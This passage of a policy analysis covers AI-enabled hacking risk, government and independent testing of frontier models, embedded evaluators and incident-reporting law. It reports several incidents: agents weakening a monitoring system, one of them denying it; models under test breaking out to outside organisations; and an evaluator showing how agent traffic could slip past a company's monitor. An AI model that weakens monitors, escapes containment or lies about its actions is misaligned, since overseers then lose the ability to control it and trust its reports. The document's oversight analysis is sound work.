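| Model | Training after the main stage, for example to refuse | Only until somebody removes the refusals |
| Deployment | Monitoring | Only if the person running the model does it |
| Deployment | Access control | No |
| Governance | Testing before release | It can inform the decision to publish, but not reverse it |

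The last column applies the evidence about open-weight models to GovAI's list. It suggests that an open release removes the safeguards companies rely on most against hackers. The list's five items do not include protecting the weights from theft, although a successful theft would remove much the same protections.

A review of this kind is limited by what companies disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring, and that there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses. For example, two companies may both report that they monitor for misuse, even if one has a team working around the clock and the other runs a keyword filter.

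### Fears of a "hackpocalypse"

By late October the Center for AI Safety was warning of a period of high risk in which AI could find flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Many flaws would then be widely known while the affected systems were still open to attack, and criminals could disrupt all kinds of services at once. Some people have started calling this a "hackpocalypse".

Its newsletter gives the example of researchers at the security company Claroty, who used AI to build working exploits against supermarket refrigeration systems in 28 minutes for about $6. Attackers had attacked the same kind of system in French supermarkets that month, though nobody has publicly confirmed that they used AI. Many shops losing their refrigeration at once would be a serious emergency, but it would not come close to ending civilisation.

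The PHP emergency partly tested the idea. Many sites were slow to install the patch, yet there were few confirmed break-ins, so the worst fears did not come true. A flaw that was easier to exploit could have led to many more break-ins.

The Center for AI Safety does not expect better AI for defenders to be enough, because organisations already fail to use the defences they have. It wants the technology industry and regulators to work together on the reasons for this failure. Its view seems right, given how many PHP sites were running versions too old to receive normal updates.

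### What the centres can do

A research centre can ask questions that no single company has much reason to ask. A developer wants to know whether its own model is safe enough to release, whereas GovAI could ask what happens when many attackers have the same ability, wherever they got it. GovAI also pointed out that developers' frameworks might let them all become as lax as the least careful one.

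The centres also supply staff to AI developers and government. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and AISI among the places its alumni went that year. AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of CSER and another Cambridge centre, works with government and industry to put policies into practice.

None of these centres can block a request, ban an account or repair a program. They are also small. GovAI credits the worm report to two authors and the power-grid report to one, while Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to security and safety work in November alone. Research takes time as well. The worm survey was about damage in 2026, but GovAI didn't publish the results until July. If hacking ability doubles every few months, even a careful study can be out of date by the time it is published.

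More staff would not remove the need for company data. To replace the survey's guesses, GovAI would need to know how many accounts try to build a worm, how skilled their owners are and how far they get. Developers' logs contain much of this information. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts shows that a company can publish useful information without exposing its users. In September, GovAI proposed that outside assessors work inside the companies.

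The centres' independence is limited too. Their researchers may have no product to sell, but they depend on universities that can withdraw support. The Future of Humanity Institute contributed more authors to the 2018 paper than any other organisation, and Oxford closed it before most of the paper's forecasts about hacking came true.

The field has financial and career ties to the industry it studies. CSER's *Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes close work with people in technology companies and a project funded by the Future of Life Institute. That institute's early grants for AI safety came largely from a donation by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer xAI. A researcher who hopes to work at Google DeepMind may also hesitate to criticise it. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding to please a company, and GovAI's criticism of safety frameworks is some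 evidence against it. Still, a centre that assesses a developer's safeguards should publish what it or its staff have received from that developer.

### The critics' case

In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-time critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment argue that the AI safety debate has spent too much effort on far-fetched routes to extinction. They accept that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with AI, but argue that worry about machines with aims of their own has drawn time and attention away from the more obvious danger of people misusing them.

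Some writers argue that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, and on this point they are right. They cite a 2025 RAND study of ways AI might cause extinction, which ruled out nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. A centre that applied the extinction standard strictly would hardly study cyberattacks.

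The centres have not applied it that way in practice. GovAI measures the harm from worms in dollars and the harm from blackouts by the number of people who lose power. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues themselves complained that researchers had paid more attention to unintended harm than to deliberate misuse. The criticism therefore applies more to the wider debate than to the centres' work on hacking.

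The essay also goes too far in claiming that every high-profile incident of models misbehaving involved deliberate tests of their limits. OpenAI reported in October that two of its agents had weakened a monitoring system during internal tasks, and that one had denied it. Such monitoring can also help catch human attackers, so model misbehaviour and human misuse are less separate than the essay suggests.

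A deeper disagreement is about tiny probabilities. If an event had a 0.1 percent chance each year of killing 100 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, which would justify a great deal of prevention. The critics answer that such numbers look precise but rest on untested assumptions. This objection is strong for cyberattacks. GovAI had to ask experts for estimates because there have been so few destructive worms, and no blackout close to the one it describes.

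In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine the pace of its effects. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For hacking, that would mean automatic updates, backups that work and clinics that can treat patients while their computers are down. These measures help defend against attacks using any model, including one that no developer controls.

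The centres can fairly reply that they have made similar proposals. The 2018 report included a proposal for built-in protection for small organisations, and the Center for AI Safety attributes much of the danger to unused defences. But resilience takes time to build. A hospital may need years to replace its old equipment, and if safeguards keep the best hacking models away from most criminals for even five months, the hospital can use that time to start.

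## What governments and outside evaluators would need

Most public evidence about safeguards comes from the developers that built them, who choose what to measure and publish. To check their account, outsiders would need to test models and safeguards before release, inspect how staff work inside the company, collect reports of jailbreaks and break-ins, warn others, and stop a release when necessary. Governments and nonprofits already do parts of this, but mostly with the developers' permission.

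### Testing before release

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States test frontier models for their governments, but neither can force a company to hand over a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, a third of it from a loan. Anthropic took in that much every three hours in the first nine months of 2026. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which works out to nearly $90 million.

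Running the tests is cheap. Ten attempts at AISI's 32-step network attack cost about $850 in tokens with Claude Opus 4.6. The main expense is hiring people who can build harder networks and find new jailbreaks. Fifty such people at $300,000 each would use up CAISI's whole budget.

AISI has produced more visible results with its funding than CAISI, including this year's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 and its tests on a hardened network. Transformer points out that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison may be unfair to CAISI, whose agreements with developers allow classified testing that would never appear in a system card. CAISI said in May, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

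CAISI's weak standing inside the government is a bigger problem than its size. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the White House pushed out CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and that Chris Fall took over. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models.

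The pause was either short or partial. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16, and joined AISI in reporting on Kimi K3 in July. Both models are Chinese, so the reports don't help anyone check the safeguards of an American company. They are still useful, and the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited earlier work of that kind in CAISI's defence.

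CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matches President Trump's September 29 order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a familiar role of making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The centre also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, a duty that is in tension with judging whether the same technology is safe.

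AISI has more money and influence, but it still depends on invitations from developers, and it did not test Fable 5.1 before the model's release in September. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published guidance for outside evaluators that covers how to draw out a model's full ability, but such methods are of little use to evaluators who don't have access to the model.

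### The executive order of June 2

Trump's order of June 2 was meant to give government testers earlier access. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, among others, to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains what a developer may do under it:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model"
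- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners

Under Trump's executive order on AI cybersecurity, the NSA's director decides which models the government evaluates, and the order gives no specifics on safety testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). It requires no licence or approval for a new model. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but put it off, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks.

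Thirty days would be far better than the roughly two days AISI took to produce its first results on Fable 5. But "up to 30 days" could mean only three, and a company can decline altogether.

Fable 5 came out a week after the signing, long before the deadline for designing the scheme, and officials stopped it with export controls instead. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown. Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's shortage of money therefore explains only part of what went wrong in June, because nobody had to take its results into account.

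### Inspecting practice inside the company

A tester with access only to the model can't tell how long a suspicious account waits for review or whether anybody reads the alerts, so someone has to look inside the company to find out.

Six companies have promised to allow a version of this. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding"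 and praised the companies' "self-policing".

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance (quoted in CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

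The accord also focuses more on what models do on their own than on how people misuse them. Its controls cover cybersecurity in general, but its specific promise is that models won't hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An auditor could confirm that without reviewing any jailbreak reports.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that independent evaluators work permanently inside a developer's offices, with the same access as employees who do similar risk work. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board.

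Trials this year suggest that outsiders do find flaws this way. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting made the agents' traffic look like something else, so most of it would probably escape monitoring. METR thought nobody would have guessed this without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. Another bug left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of hearing about it.

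METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, had a harder time at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had six days on site and could not query the model involved. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. A later visit went better. In October, METR reported that one person from each organisation had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities.

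The Center for AI Safety reported in October that Anthropic had since brought in six METR employees on an ongoing basis. That is roughly one for every 800 people at the company, so the six will have to choose carefully what to examine.

Embedded evaluations may not cover customer misuse. Charnock and colleagues recommend a minimum scope that includes how a company monitors and limits its own agents and whether its models are aligned. That scope fits the summer's test break-ins, but an embedded evaluator of misuse would need to do different work, such as rerunning a random sample of jailbreaks the company had marked as fixed, or planting known attacks in the account-review queue and timing the response.

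### Who controls the access

Each American nuclear plant has at least two resident government inspectors, whom the owner can't remove, and bank supervisors are permanently present in the largest banks. METR, by contrast, works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings.

METR's record so far is reassuring. Anthropic's February risk report argued that the danger from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. But this good outcome depends on the character of the two organisations, and a different company might pick a gentler reviewer.

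Charnock and colleagues borrow several protections from banking and auditing. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest, wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed, and rotate between assignments. They would also avoid large commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result. AVERI, an auditing organisation, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and took no payment for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Each of these protections also shrinks the already small pool of qualified people.

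Redaction needs the most care. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed letting developers remove commercially sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A company could plausibly call the number of open jailbreak reports commercially sensitive. It would help if evaluators and developers agreed, before the work began, on a short list of figures that nobody may redact.

Voluntary inspection also puts the companies that agree to it at a disadvantage, because they risk embarrassment and lawsuits that other companies avoid by refusing. Only a law requiring all of them to allow inspection would change that.

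### Collecting reports and passing on warnings

People who find a jailbreak normally tell the developer. Anthropic promises to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, but that is a company commitment. The law mostly deals with published plans and serious harm.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
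| Safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Outside evaluation | No audit required | No audit required | Expected of companies that sign the Code of Practice |
| Reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
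| Power to stop a model | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

California also requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default. Illinois has gone further on audits. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance, Charnock and colleagues note. Such an audit can establish that a company followed its plan, but a company that followed a weak plan would still pass.

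California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. A European fine of 3% of its revenue for those nine months would be about $1 billion. The European rules are the strongest on paper, but MINT Research reports a complaint from Carly Tryens of AVERI that they require secure, private audits while giving little guidance on how to carry them out.

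California's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developer. It would usually exclude a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone, and probably also the break-ins at three companies that Google confirmed about four months late.

The deadlines are also long compared with the speed of hacking. An attacker working at the pace of the hacker who used Cairn would break into about 70 more websites in 15 days and about 14 in 72 hours. A useful warning has to reach other developers and possible victims within hours, before anyone has worked out exactly what happened.

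No single body does that job for AI misuse. Anthropic and Microsoft each saw a different part of the same Russian-speaking spying operation. CAISI convenes a task force of experts from across the American government, but it evaluates models and doesn't warn businesses such as web shops. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports, which would fill much of the gap, but CAISI could hardly staff it around the clock on $15 million a year.

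### Stopping a release

The developer usually makes this decision now, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. American officials showed in June that they could also make it, using a law written for exports.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that Congress give the government power to stop or discourage the release of any model that seriously risks causing a catastrophe. Fines would scale with worldwide revenue and rise for repeat offences. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, run a serious security programme, and have at least one independent evaluator publish a review. Anthropic, which lost two products to an order issued on a Friday evening, also wants limits on the government's power. By late October, the company had reportedly sent lawmakers a draft bill.

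Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety worries to lobby for rules that give them a "moat" against competitors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson prefers to enforce existing law, and that the FTC has opened an investigation of several AI companies, in which it will probably compel testimony and documents.

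The worry that compliance costs favor incumbents is reasonable, because much of the cost is fixed. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $44 billion, roughly Anthropic's rate this year, and 4 percent for one with $500 million.

Anthropic proposes exempting small companies. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects start-ups, but it would also let a small developer publish an open-weight model that hacks as well as GPT-6 Astra without having to test it. For hacking, a threshold based on what the model can do would be better, with the government paying for small developers' tests so that the cost doesn't keep them out of the market.

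Under Ferguson's approach, investigators can punish a company that lied about its safeguards, but they normally act after the harm is done, and a company can be truthful about safeguards that are too weak.

A government with the power to block releases would also need competent people to exercise it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has gutted agencies and is too open to outside interests to be trusted with overseeing AI risks. Congress has discussed strengthening the testing centre. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish it in law, making it harder to sideline, and Transformer reports that the draft would raise its funding to $20 million. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. Developers would need a licensed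 auditor but could ignore its recommendations. An early version would also have overridden some state laws, which cost it most Democratic support. Anthropic opposes overriding state safety laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the one Anthropic has proposed.

I would put funding and legal standing first. In June the government had the power to stop a model but no agreed way to judge whether it should. Giving it another power without adding testers would not fix that.

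### A checklist

Each requirement here addresses a failure from 2026. Companies could show that they meet most of their requirements by publishing numbers they probably already have. Evaluators and governments mainly need access, staff and laws.

| Who | What adequate capacity requires | What went wrong in 2026 | How an outsider could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Treat hacking tests as dangerous in themselves | Models under test at four developers broke into outside organisations | An independent evaluator confirms the containment, and the company publishes every escape |
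| Companies | Have safeguards ready when a model ships | Anthropic's misuse classifiers fell behind its newest models | The system card gives the date the safeguards passed their tests, and it precedes the release |
| Companies | Repair jailbreaks as fast as reports arrive | Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a public reporting programme for its jailbreaks | Quarterly counts of reports received, still open and reopened, with the age of the oldest |
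| Companies | Catch abusers quickly | Attackers used stolen keys to Claude for weeks | Median time to detection, and the share of cases that outsiders found first |
| Companies | Give defenders access in an emergency | Safeguards blocked Hugging Face's staff while they investigated a break-in | Published waiting times, and a timed drill with a real defender |
| Evaluators | Get the model and its safeguards early enough to matter | AISI did not test Fable 5.1 before release | The system card states who had access, to which version and for how long |
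| Evaluators | Have enough people for the evidence | Investigators at OpenAI relied on unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis | The report states how much of the material people checked |
| Evaluators | Control their own findings | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public detail | The report marks redactions and whether they affect its conclusions |
| Governments | Judge a jailbreak within days | Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks | A published procedure and rating scale, tried out before the next emergency |
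| Governments | Let testers publish | Officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its reports | Regular public assessments of American models as well as Chinese ones |
| Governments | Require prompt reports of break-ins and serious jailbreaks | Google confirmed three break-ins about four months late | A legal deadline that covers incidents without injuries, and a yearly count of reports |
| Governments | Be able to stop a release narrowly | The June order cut off defenders along with everyone else | A law that names who decides, on what evidence, and how defenders keep access |
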